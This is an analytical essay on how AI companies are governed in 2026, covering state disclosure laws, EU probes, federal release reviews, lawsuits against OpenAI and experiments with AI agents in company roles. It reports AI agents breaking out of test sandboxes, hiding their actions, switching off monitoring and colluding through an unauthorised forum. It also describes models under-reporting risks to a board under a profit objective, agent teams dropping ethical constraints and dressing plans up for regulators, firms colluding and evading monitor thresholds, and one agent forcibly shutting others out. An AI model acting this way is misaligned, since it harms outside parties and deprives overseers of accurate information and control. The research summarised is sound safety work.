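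Anthropic held its Mythos model back from general release in 2026. *AI 162 Visions of Mythos* includes Anthropic's statement that the model was very expensive to run and that the company wanted to make it more efficient before any general release. This is a more ordinary explanation than the one many people drew, who took the decision as a sign of how dangerous the model was. Model 2 also stayed unreleased, but Anthropic was already getting value from it internally.

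GPT-6.1 Astra is a better counterexample, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch while a competitor went ahead with its own. It is not decisive, because the model also carried legal risk and had flaws customers would have noticed. A model that was profitable, popular with users and dangerous mainly to third parties would be a much clearer test, but no company is publicly known to have permanently withheld one.

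The clearest commercial sacrifice came in early 2026, when Anthropic, on safety grounds, rejected the US Defense Department's terms for using its models. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (2026). Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

Anthropic nevertheless stayed at the frontier and later listed its shares at an enormous valuation. This counts against the strict version of the argument, in which any company that puts principle before revenue can no longer compete. Anthropic might even have gained from the refusal, if customers or researchers admired the decision. But the Defense Department still got an AI supplier, so Anthropic's objectives had much less influence on what the department could buy than on what Anthropic sold.

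A more modest version of the argument still holds, which is that companies can be somewhat cautious while they have money and a lead, but less so as rivals catch up. Axios quotes Freedman as saying that how long the current efforts last and how strong they are will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. OpenAI's leaders now make a similar case. In the essay described in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, they propose that no developer should pass certain capability thresholds without showing that it has sufficient safeguards, so that more cautious companies do not lose business to the others. A company cannot impose that condition on its rivals, however good its board or its intentions.

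## What government control of AI companies has done so far

Three American states have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to disclose how they handle severe risks. The European Union can fine developers, the White House has negotiated with them over particular models, and ten states are suing OpenAI. Few of these measures let an official block a model's release.

### State disclosure laws

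California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and imposes heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* puts the threshold for such a risk at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. The developer must also publish a report on each new model before deploying it. Every three months, it must normally send the state a summary of the risks from using its own models internally, so officials get some information even about systems the company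 never sells.

SB 53 gives officials no power to stop a release. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish a required document, lies about its compliance or doesn't report an incident. Anthropic took in $1 million in revenue about every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026. The protection for whistleblowers may therefore matter more than the fines. Companies may not retaliate against covered employees who disclose catastrophic risks, and those employees can sue companies that do.

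The duty to report incidents is narrow. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The term covers unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), a loss of control that injures someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get round safety controls. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so the company's duty to report the break-in probably depended on whether the agents' attempts to hide their actions counted as that kind of deception. If an agent broke into another company openly, its developer might not have to report it.

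New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, and Illinois's SB 315 follow a similar pattern. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that the New York bill, then awaiting signature, would also have prohibited the release of "high-risk models". That ban would have given the state power to stop a company, but California's law has no such ban, and *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (WTOP News, 2026) describes the three states' laws as similar in most ways.

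Illinois was the first state to require an outside audit every year. New York requires only one, when a developer becomes large enough for its law to apply. Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*. But the governor signed the law only in July 2026. Its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk starts in 2027. The audits, published frameworks and incident reports start in 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026).

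California's law is the only one of the three with a record to examine, but Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, said in February that it was too soon to judge (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). OpenAI already had a safety framework before the law required one. The law discourages the company from dropping or misdescribing the framework, but lets it choose most of the content. California may go further. Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, and on 18 November the state recommended safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026).

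### The European Union's first investigations

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose serious risks to assess and reduce those risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion, roughly a thousand times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

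The European Commission hasn't fined Anthropic or OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. Until then it had sent only requests for information, which the companies answered on 24 November. It asked how many times their agents had broken into outside systems, whether any European organisation was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments.

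The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research done before a model reaches the market, and the agents escaped during tests. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Commission can punish a company for an escape but can't inspect the sandbox beforehand, so its power over testing resembles liability. Bloomberg's sources suggest a broader theory, in which an escape could show that the company failed to assess risks during its internal research. This would give the Commission a say in how companies prepare their tests.

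OpenAI had begun to tighten its test environments before the Commission asked its first questions in October, so the inquiry cannot have prompted those changes. The prospect of a large fine might have contributed to them, since the companies knew when the Commission's powers would begin.

### Bargaining over releases in Washington

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a way for the federal government to examine models before release. It deals mainly with the danger that models will find weaknesses in computer networks, which Anthropic's Mythos had shown an unusual ability to do. Agencies develop a classified test of cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government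 access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Under the order's terms, nothing in this scheme authorises mandatory licensing, so developers can decline to take part without breaking any rule.

Officials had stronger means of persuasion outside the order. In the summer, Amazon flagged a jailbreak, a way of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, and the government eventually put export controls on Anthropic in a dispute over its Fable and Mythos models. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* describes the months that followed as a scramble of licensing requirements and talks with agencies that sometimes disagreed. OpenAI then negotiated with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 widely. Officials eventually signaled approval to both companies, though the White House insisted that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's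 decision.

These negotiations are the best evidence so far that a government changed what AI companies did, because officials restricted or delayed access to finished models that the companies wanted to sell. The pressure came from trade powers and the companies' need for the government's goodwill, not from a safety statute. It is less clear that the public became safer. Officials and companies had no shared scale for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify intervention, and one person familiar with the matter told Axios that such a scale might have made the export controls unnecessary. A company that doesn't know what officials will object to can't design a model to satisfy them, so bargaining over a finished model has little effect on the earlier choices that make it safe or dangerous.

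In early August, the leading companies agreed to a fuller version of the voluntary scheme, which the administration decided not to publish. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports its terms. The scheme covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said neither condition was clearly defined. Under the scheme, companies should submit models that are as close to launch-ready as possible. Aghion and Tirole's model suggests a drawback to this timing, because a reviewer faces the most pressure to hurry when a valuable product is waiting. During the review, the company's employees would have limited access to the model. Enforcing that term would give officials some control over internal use, which most launch-based rules don't cover.

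### The autumn accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, though Trump called it "morally binding".

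Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers of oversight. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any faults. The companies will meet to work out standards among themselves, and the government doesn't appoint auditors or prescribe testing methods.

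OpenAI already had a board-level safety committee with power to halt a launch, so the accord requires little new of it. Such a committee could make more difference at Alphabet or Meta, which have no body charged with protecting a mission. But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Every overseer in the accord is inside the company or chosen by it, and the companies' objectives are unchanged.

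The government soon sounded less relaxed. Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide and had interacted improperly with government websites. During tests, its agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump created on 4 October, responded that companies must report security incidents and repair the harm, and that this process "is not optional" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*).

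Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the task force, said officials had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations patch their systems. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) also quotes him on who is to blame when an AI product hacks a website: "If your product does that, you are responsible." The task force is considering mandatory incident reporting and has until early February 2027 to make recommendations.

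For now, the statement's demand carries no known penalty. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the report of the requirement did not specify how officials would monitor compliance or what sanctions they could impose. Anthropic had disclosed its incidents before the task force said disclosure was compulsory, and it told the task force that the activity had stopped. The harder case is a company that wants to keep an incident quiet and expects nobody else to notice it. After the export controls on Anthropic, such a company might still fear officials' displeasure, but it would have no specific penalty to weigh against the embarrassment of reporting.

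### Lawsuits as a price on harm

By suing OpenAI, states are testing whether they can make unsafe conduct expensive without first writing rules for it. Florida sued in June 2026, alleging that the company had concealed serious risks of ChatGPT and ignored internal warnings. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten counts, including negligence and strict liability, and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October. According to the Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026), they say ChatGPT harms children, feeds delusions and coaches people to hurt themselves or others, in what prosecutors called a reckless pursuit of profit.

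California's suit of 16 November concerns the development of models. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and that the break-in at Hugging Face was the predictable result of a culture that puts growth above safety (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). He is alleging a conflict problem, whereas OpenAI's account describes a competence problem. The company's spokesman replied that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge. Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had broken into outside systems during tests, which supports him. But the same pattern could appear if every lab were hurrying, so his reply doesn't settle whether OpenAI took enough care.

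Bonta's claims rest on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, which are much broader than SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation. The state also wants disgorgement, which means giving up profits made through the misconduct.

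The cost of a judgment would depend heavily on how the court counts violations. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted each occasion as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total about $400,000, which would not change any decision at a company of OpenAI's size. If the court instead found that OpenAI's statements had misled a million users, and counted each user as a violation, the penalties would be $2.5 billion per defendant.

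Disgorgement could cost more, but it is weakened as a deterrent by the chance that the company won't be caught. Suppose that skipping a safeguard earns a company $100 million, and that the state has an even chance of discovering and proving it. If the company only has to return the money when it loses, it can still expect to gain $50 million. To remove that expected gain, the court would have to add a penalty of $100 million, or $300 million if the state's chance of success were one in four. OpenAI's gain from a weak sandbox is also hard to measure, since the escaped agents brought in no revenue and the benefit was probably faster development.

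Florida also wants to hold Altman personally liable. In the complaint, the Attorney General accuses him of reckless and wilful conduct as chief executive. A personal judgment would affect a manager's choices more directly than one against his company, unless the company or an insurer paid it.

Several of the states' demands would require judges to oversee AI development. In September, Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval. Florida argues in its motion that AI executives have in effect asked the government to "tie them to the mast" (WLRN, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026). The eight states want to bar OpenAI from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values (Report.az, *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young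 users*, 2026). A judge who granted that order would need a way to tell whether a model was aligned, and researchers have not agreed on a test.

No court has ruled on California's claims. OpenAI announced its pause in training three days before Florida filed the September motion, and it had started strengthening its safeguards well before California sued. Florida's first suit didn't prevent the later Hugging Face break-in, but that suit was mostly about how ChatGPT treats its users, so it gave OpenAI little reason to build a better sandbox.

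But the litigation has already given officials information. OpenAI's count of more than 80 incidents reached the public through Bonta's complaint, after an investigation and a subpoena. His office says OpenAI has still not answered detailed questions. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that the complaint also draws on the company's own publications, including its October disclosure that internal agents had been able to switch off monitoring. A company that expects its published findings to appear in a complaint has a reason to publish less. A duty to report incidents, with a penalty for failing to report, would counteract this, so liability works better alongside compulsory disclosure.

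### What the company chiefs propose

The leaders of the three best-known laboratories have all asked for regulation. By mid-July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had each published a plan for outside testing of frontier models before release, under US-led standards. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* compares the existing bodies they modelled their plans on. OpenAI also published a more detailed blueprint for federal law in June. The Institute for Security and Technology has analysed it clause by clause.

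| Proposal | Model | Who is in charge | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers | A standards body funded by industry under federal oversight | Voluntary reviews at first, which could later become a condition of selling |
| Altman | The International Atomic Energy Agency | An international forum led by the US | Countries and companies without certification could lose access to frontier models and markets |
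| OpenAI's federal blueprint | None named | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing office | Mandatory evaluation, but no power to block |
| Amodei | The Federal Aviation Administration | A federal agency | Can block or reverse a release from the first day |

The plans differ most over what happens when a test goes badly or doesn't finish. Amodei's plan would let the government keep the model off the market, while OpenAI's blueprint would let the company launch it anyway, including when CAISI missed its deadline for finishing the test. An understaffed CAISI would therefore have almost no effect on releases under OpenAI's blueprint. If releases required approval first, the same staff shortage would delay every release, which would harm users but give companies a strong reason to support a bigger CAISI budget.

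OpenAI's blueprint would also write the main state laws into federal law and then override the states. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that Congress could displace state laws immediately, although there are no agreed methods yet for measuring loss of control or a model's ability to improve itself. This might leave a few years with no state rules and no workable federal ones. The blueprint would preserve companies' liability for severe harm, which would give its other duties some force, but it states this only as a general principle.

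Altman has since asked for stronger government control in an emergency. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, he has talked with the White House about building tools to slow AI development, and wants the government to decide when to use them. Amodei also demanded tighter controls on chips and on the techniques that help Chinese developers copy American models. Those controls might make the world safer, and would also protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors.

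### Objections to government control

Regulators usually know much less than the companies. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, says that fewer than 1 percent of people with doctorates in AI go into government. CAISI has an operating budget of $15 million, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that it needs $84 million a year to do its assigned work. More money would help, and government testing can find important problems. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations by two leading models, which had created fake identities and sent deceptive emails. But the institute had given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards for the test, and a poorly contained test can cause the harm it is meant to detect.

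Even a well-informed regulator can regulate the wrong thing. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and found two common faults. A rule may do little about the harm that motivated it, or it may serve one goal at the expense of another. For example, lawmakers worried about bioweapons might propose to license language models. But the researchers found that Wikipedia offered much the same pointers as a chatbot, and suggested that controls on laboratories and suppliers of materials might achieve more.

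Their example is dated because 2026 models, unlike an encyclopedia, can find and exploit unknown software flaws, but their test is still useful for the new rules. Washington's review scheme apparently leaves out open-weight models, although Chinese models of that type are among those that worry officials most. The EU exempts testing, which is where the summer's break-ins began. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies with high revenue, so a small company with a very dangerous model would escape them. These gaps are reasons to redraw the rules, as Guha and colleagues also recommend. Shavell's comparison suggests that liability is less prone to such gaps.

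Large firms also help write the rules. An early draft of the June order gave the government up to 90 days with a new model. Some industry officials pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and the final order allowed 30. Trump had postponed the signing after the industry objected, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*. In California, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill before signing SB 53, which omitted the earlier bill's outside audits. A political fund whose backers include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman raised more than $100 million and campaigned against the sponsor of New York's bill.

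Lobbying of this kind weakens rules, whereas critics of the chief executives' plans fear that strict certification will keep out start-ups and open-source developers. The revenue threshold in the state laws partly addresses this concern by sparing small companies the most expensive duties. The large companies also sometimes disagree. OpenAI raised concerns about SB 53, while Anthropic endorsed it. Illinois adopted annual audits despite objections from TechNet, an industry group that said auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments. Anthropic's support for a rule is weak evidence that the rule is bad. A better test is whether the rule could ever stop Anthropic from doing something profitable.

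Outsiders can't assess the federal review scheme because they can't read it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only tech companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes heavy regulation, called the scheme a de facto licensing regime negotiated behind closed doors. The administration has a fair reason to classify the test questions, since they could guide an attacker or let a company train its model to pass, but that reason doesn't apply to the threshold for review, the list of trusted partners or the outcome of each review. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether officials are more lenient with a company they favour.

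Governments also want things other than safety. The June order opens with American dominance in AI and the dangers of "overly burdensome regulation", and Trump said he had delayed it partly because he feared losing ground to China. The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic is another example. An official who can delay a release for safety reasons can also delay one to win a concession, or approve a dangerous model that the military wants.

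Dividing the power among several governments offers some protection, because their other aims differ. California and the European Commission can pursue a company that the federal government prefers to leave alone. State attorneys general have political ambitions of their own, however, and the Commission has to consider American retaliation. The federal government is also trying to limit the states' role. An order of December 2025 discouraged states from regulating AI, a draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some of their laws, and the Justice Department has joined a suit by Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

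## Experiments with AI models in company roles

Researchers can give an AI model a job at an invented company, change one paragraph of its instructions and repeat the task hundreds of times. Any difference in the model's decisions beyond chance must then come from that paragraph. This comes close to rerunning a company's decision with a different bonus scheme and everything else unchanged, which researchers cannot do at a real company.

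The results are also directly relevant to AI companies, which now give much of their own work to AI agents. In September 2026, a team of agents at Anthropic wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in under two weeks. A Russian report, *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), describes a second attempt, in which one lead agent divided the work among 999 others and people hardly intervened. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI put 10,000 agents on another mathematical problem. The objectives in the agents' instructions affect how these companies' work gets done.

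### A profit objective and what the board hears

In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), Eric So of the MIT Sloan School of Management gave eight models the role of financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products. The assistant reported to the chief financial officer and the board. In each trial, it read one document that combined an ambiguous warning sign with an expert's reassurance. In one document, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, and the safety coordinator noted that the board's threshold was five. Another showed near misses clustering on one shift, which the plant's safety manager attributed to good reporting. The third concerned a cleaning product whose eye-irritation score was on the boundary for a stronger warning label.

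In the control trials, the models received no objective. In the main treatment, a short paragraph made the company's profitability their primary objective. It also said that they would be judged on sorting issues correctly, without escalating routine variation or missing material risks. A third version also spelled out the consequences of both errors. Each combination of model, document and instructions ran 50 times, for 3,600 trials in total.

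The profit objective raised the share of dismissive judgements, in which a model accepted the reassurance and did not flag the problem, by 6.8 percentage points. The share of trials in which the models recommended telling the board fell from 74.4 to 60.5 percent, and was 66.0 percent when the instructions spelled out both kinds of cost. Company policy in every version told the models to escalate safety trends that suggested systemic risk, so the objective changed how they applied the same rule.

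The models acknowledged the danger in more than 99 percent of their reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before it answers. Without a profit objective, 56.0 percent of the traces contained financial reasons for escalating, such as the cost of later liability, and 24.2 percent contained financial reasons for dismissing the risk. With the objective, the first figure fell to 46.1 percent and the second rose to 36.1 percent. A written trace may not reflect what produced the answer, so this is weaker evidence than the recommendations. But the models also rated the same facts as less severe when they had the profit objective. A board could deal with missing reports by asking to see every document, but it would have more trouble correcting for reports that understate the danger.

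This board was not clearly worse off. The documents were deliberately ambiguous, so nobody can say which recommendations were right, and a board that hears about three-quarters of all borderline matters may have little time for each. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that management can change what a board learns by changing an objective, without telling anyone to hide anything.

The effect also varied widely between models. Dismissive judgements rose by 20.7 points for OpenAI's o4-mini and by more than 15 for xAI's Grok 3 Mini, but hardly at all for Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3. A company could therefore avoid much of the problem by choosing its models carefully. In a small follow-up, the effect on o4-mini fell from about 20 points to 3 when the model reasoned for longer. Every model escalated clear dangers, such as an immediate fire-safety violation, whatever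 its objective. The risk is greatest when signs of danger are early and uncertain, which is also when an AI company's overseers depend most on what staff choose to tell them.

### Adding safety to the objective

Few AI companies will give up profit as an objective, so a more realistic reform is to add safety alongside it. In a second study of 3,240 trials with four models, So tested several wordings of the objective. He removed the sentence about sorting issues correctly because it might itself have discouraged escalation. The table shows how much some of the objectives raised dismissive judgements compared with no objective. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the wording had no effect.

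| Objective | Change in dismissive judgements | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize growth | +9.7 points | 0.003 |
| Profit | +8.3 points | 0.011 |
| Sound business judgment | +7.2 points | 0.027 |
| Stakeholder aligned | +6.4 points | 0.051 |
| Profit plus safety | +6.4 points | 0.051 |
| Safety only | +0.6 points | 0.93 |

These figures are only suggestive evidence that "safety only" produces more careful judgements than "profit plus safety". Each p-value compares one wording with no objective, and the study does not test the two wordings against each other directly. They differ by 5.8 points. With 360 trials for each wording, the standard error of that difference is about 3.2 points, so the plausible range is from slightly below zero to about 12 points, and the p-value is roughly 0.06 to 0.08. A larger study could easily find a much smaller difference. The evidence that adding safety improves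 on profit alone is weaker still, because those two wordings differ by only 1.9 points.

Models given the "safety only" objective were also no more careful than models given no objective. In So's view, this shows that the models were not simply following instructions, because a safety objective would then have made them more cautious. Another possibility is that the models may already have been about as cautious without an objective as a sentence in a prompt could make them. In either case, a company using these models would do better to remove the profit objective than to add a safety objective beside it, much as cutting the reward for capability can protect safety in the multitask problem. The "stakeholder aligned" wording raised dismissals by as much as "profit plus safety" did, although this result too could be chance. It is a warning for public benefit corporations, whose directors have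 to balance several interests.

The models may not have been strictly pursuing profit. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which models had the objective of maximising quarterly returns, and concealment preserved or forfeited their gains depending on the condition. A consistent profit-seeker would conceal less when concealment costs money. In one version of the task, the objective raised concealment in Google's Gemma by 12 points when concealment preserved gains, and still by 3 points when it forfeited them. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points.

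The effect shrank when concealment was costly, so the models may have responded partly to the money. However, the comparison was exploratory, and checks on how well the models represented the payoffs fell below standard. If the result holds, the language of profit may influence a model partly by leading it to imitate a certain kind of businessman, and refining the incentives described in the prompt would not fully correct that.

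### Teams that drop constraints

A company can also divide a job among several agents and have them check one another. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks where the profitable course conflicted with the ethical one. Ten were consulting assignments based on American enforcement actions against companies. In the other two, the agents wrote software to recommend news articles or to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. AI models graded the consulting proposals against Anthropic's published constitution, which specifies how its Claude models should behave. The ethics scores for the software depended on how much misinformation it recommended or how many sepsis cases it missed.

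When both used Claude Opus 4.1, teams of agents scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics. In one assignment, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans, and its data showed that its most profitable customers included poor households that kept refinancing. The single agent refused to target these households and proposed financial health programmes instead. The team planned to find customers through low-income zip codes and offer them automatic refinancing. Shen and colleagues report that, on scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 1.0 on ethics and 0.1 on business, while the team scored 0.35 on ethics and 0.8 on business.

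Single agents refused more often than teams, and refusals earn high ethics scores, but the difference in refusals explains only about 22 percent of single agents' ethical advantage in the consulting tasks. Human raters who did not know which system had written each proposal also scored single agents higher, with an average of 0.72 compared with 0.38 for teams.

After reading the agents' messages, Shen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the division of labour. A manager agent splits up the task, and an agent that only searches the web or calculates financial projections considers only its own part. The team tends to drop any constraint that the manager leaves out of a sub-task. In one news run, one agent promised in the documentation to limit misinformation while another wrote code that ranked misleading articles higher, so an overseer who read only the documentation would have had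 no reason to object. Misinformation made up 88 percent of the team's top recommendations, against 20 percent for a single agent.

An informal experiment, Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, supports the same conclusion. A team of agents gradually formed a false picture of its organisation, while a single agent in the same scenario did not. The team's agents kept to their job descriptions and seldom took the initiative to correct what earlier agents had written.

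Reviewers in the software teams did little to repair the damage. Each piece of code needed another agent's approval, but reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve it without checking whether it conflicted with their own work. In one run, a reviewer approved a strategy that maximised misinformation, although the reviewer had written a more balanced algorithm itself. In the consulting teams, agents busy with their own sub-tasks ignored emails that raised ethical concerns and then left the senders out of later messages.

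Agents also tended to add caveats or compliance language to a harmful proposal instead of rejecting it. The team responded to agents' concerns about the bank's plan by keeping the targeting and adding a framework for documenting its business justification in case regulators asked.

Agents showed a similar willingness to help in the Hugging Face break-in. Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) summarises an analysis by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised forum. Once agents on the forum had worked out how to attack, more than 90 percent of the 533 active agents joined in. These agents knew that the activity was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the forum's research.

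### Changing the team or changing the agents

To find out whether a better structure would help, Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consulting organisations of 3 to 16 agents, which differed in hierarchy, in the mix of specialists and generalists, and in who could email whom. Structure made little difference. The agents' instructions mattered more. Increasing the share of agents with ordinary instructions, rather than instructions to ignore ethics, raised the ethics score and lowered the business score. This favours setting different objectives over reorganising, but the study did not test strong oversight, because it did not vary whether agents could block a proposal.

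The same paper's introduction lists experiments in which simple review failed to close the gap as one of its contributions. Neither the main text nor the appendices report such an experiment, and the conclusion leaves remedies such as monitoring agents to future work. The only evidence against review is therefore in the transcripts, which show particular reviewers failing but not how much worse the teams would have done without them.

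Under other conditions, agents that review one another may do better. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum, asked them to look for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects and had them review each other's findings. They found 266 vulnerabilities, while identical agents working separately found 21, according to Bai (2026), *Tre agenti Claude sullo stesso codice*. The forum may have contributed more to this result than the reviews did. It is also easier to check whether a vulnerability is real than whether a business plan is fair. Teams can also fail to use a member's expertise. Infobae reports that researchers at Emory and Stanford found that teams averaged an expert's view with everyone else's, even when they knew who the expert was.

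Replacing the model had a larger effect than rearranging the team. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent, reduced the ethics gap from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task. The teams' business advantage also nearly disappeared, which suggests that much of it had come from the unethical options. In the news task, the newer model made single agents and teams more cautious by the same amount, so the gap stayed at 0.14. A few consulting teams still produced proposals with very low ethics scores.

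Switching to Opus 4.5 is closer to hiring more conscientious staff than to adding a reviewer. But a newer model may differ in ability as well as values, so better coordination could explain part of the improvement.

OpenAI's models did not consistently show the gap between single agents and teams. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, so a team could not do much worse. GPT-5-mini worked poorly in teams and often failed to send emails in the right format. Because Claude's constitution is an odd standard for another company's models, Shen and colleagues also graded them against OpenAI's own published specification. Differences again appeared in only some scenarios.

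### An overseer with its own measurements

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of oversight on profit-seeking agents. In a simulated market, two AI-run firms repeatedly chose how much to produce of two goods, with prices falling as output rose. The firms could collude by each producing a different good. Some pairs of firms had no governance, and others had a written ban on collusion in their instructions. For a third group, a program monitored the market and imposed warnings, fines of 35 to 100 percent of a round's profits, and suspensions.

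Each condition had 90 runs. Severe collusion occurred in 45 of the runs without governance and in 5 of those with monitoring and penalties. The written ban did not reliably reduce collusion. Like an unenforced purpose clause, it set a rule for the firms but did not change what they gained from colluding.

The study probably overstates how well oversight works. The program checked for firms that specialised in one good and for markets that one firm dominated, and the researchers used the same two measures to judge collusion. A firm that learned to stay below the program's thresholds would score well even if it had found another way to exploit buyers. The researchers had also used pilot runs to choose penalties that reduced severe collusion, although they fixed the penalties before collecting the reported results.

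The overseer in this market also had an advantage over the board in the cleaning-products experiment, because it read every firm's output directly. The board learned only what an assistant chose to pass on, and the assistant's objective affected that choice. The consulting teams went further and prepared a favourable account for regulators. Changing an organisation's objective can therefore weaken overseers who have no independent information, even if their formal powers stay the same.

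### How far the results carry

The models in these experiments are old by the standards of late 2026. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message each other. Newer teams may therefore coordinate better. In another Anthropic test, three agents were told to rewrite the same software in different programming languages. Bai reports that about 60 percent of runs with the two oldest models ended with one agent shutting the others out by force.

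Agents running the newer Mythos 5 model held a performance contest to settle the matter peacefully. But one agent looked for measures that seemed neutral but favoured its own language, and the losing agents abandoned their user's instructions so that they could honour the agreement. Newer models can apparently avoid an old failure but have a new one that is harder to notice.

Other AI models did most of the scoring. Two people checked 100 of the outputs in the profit experiment, and the model judges agreed with each of them at least as well as the two agreed with each other. The human check on the consulting proposals was weaker, because only one crowdworker rated each proposal and the ratings correlated only moderately with the graders' (0.57). The yes-or-no recommendations on whether to tell the board and the software scores, which came from running the code, depend least on such judges.

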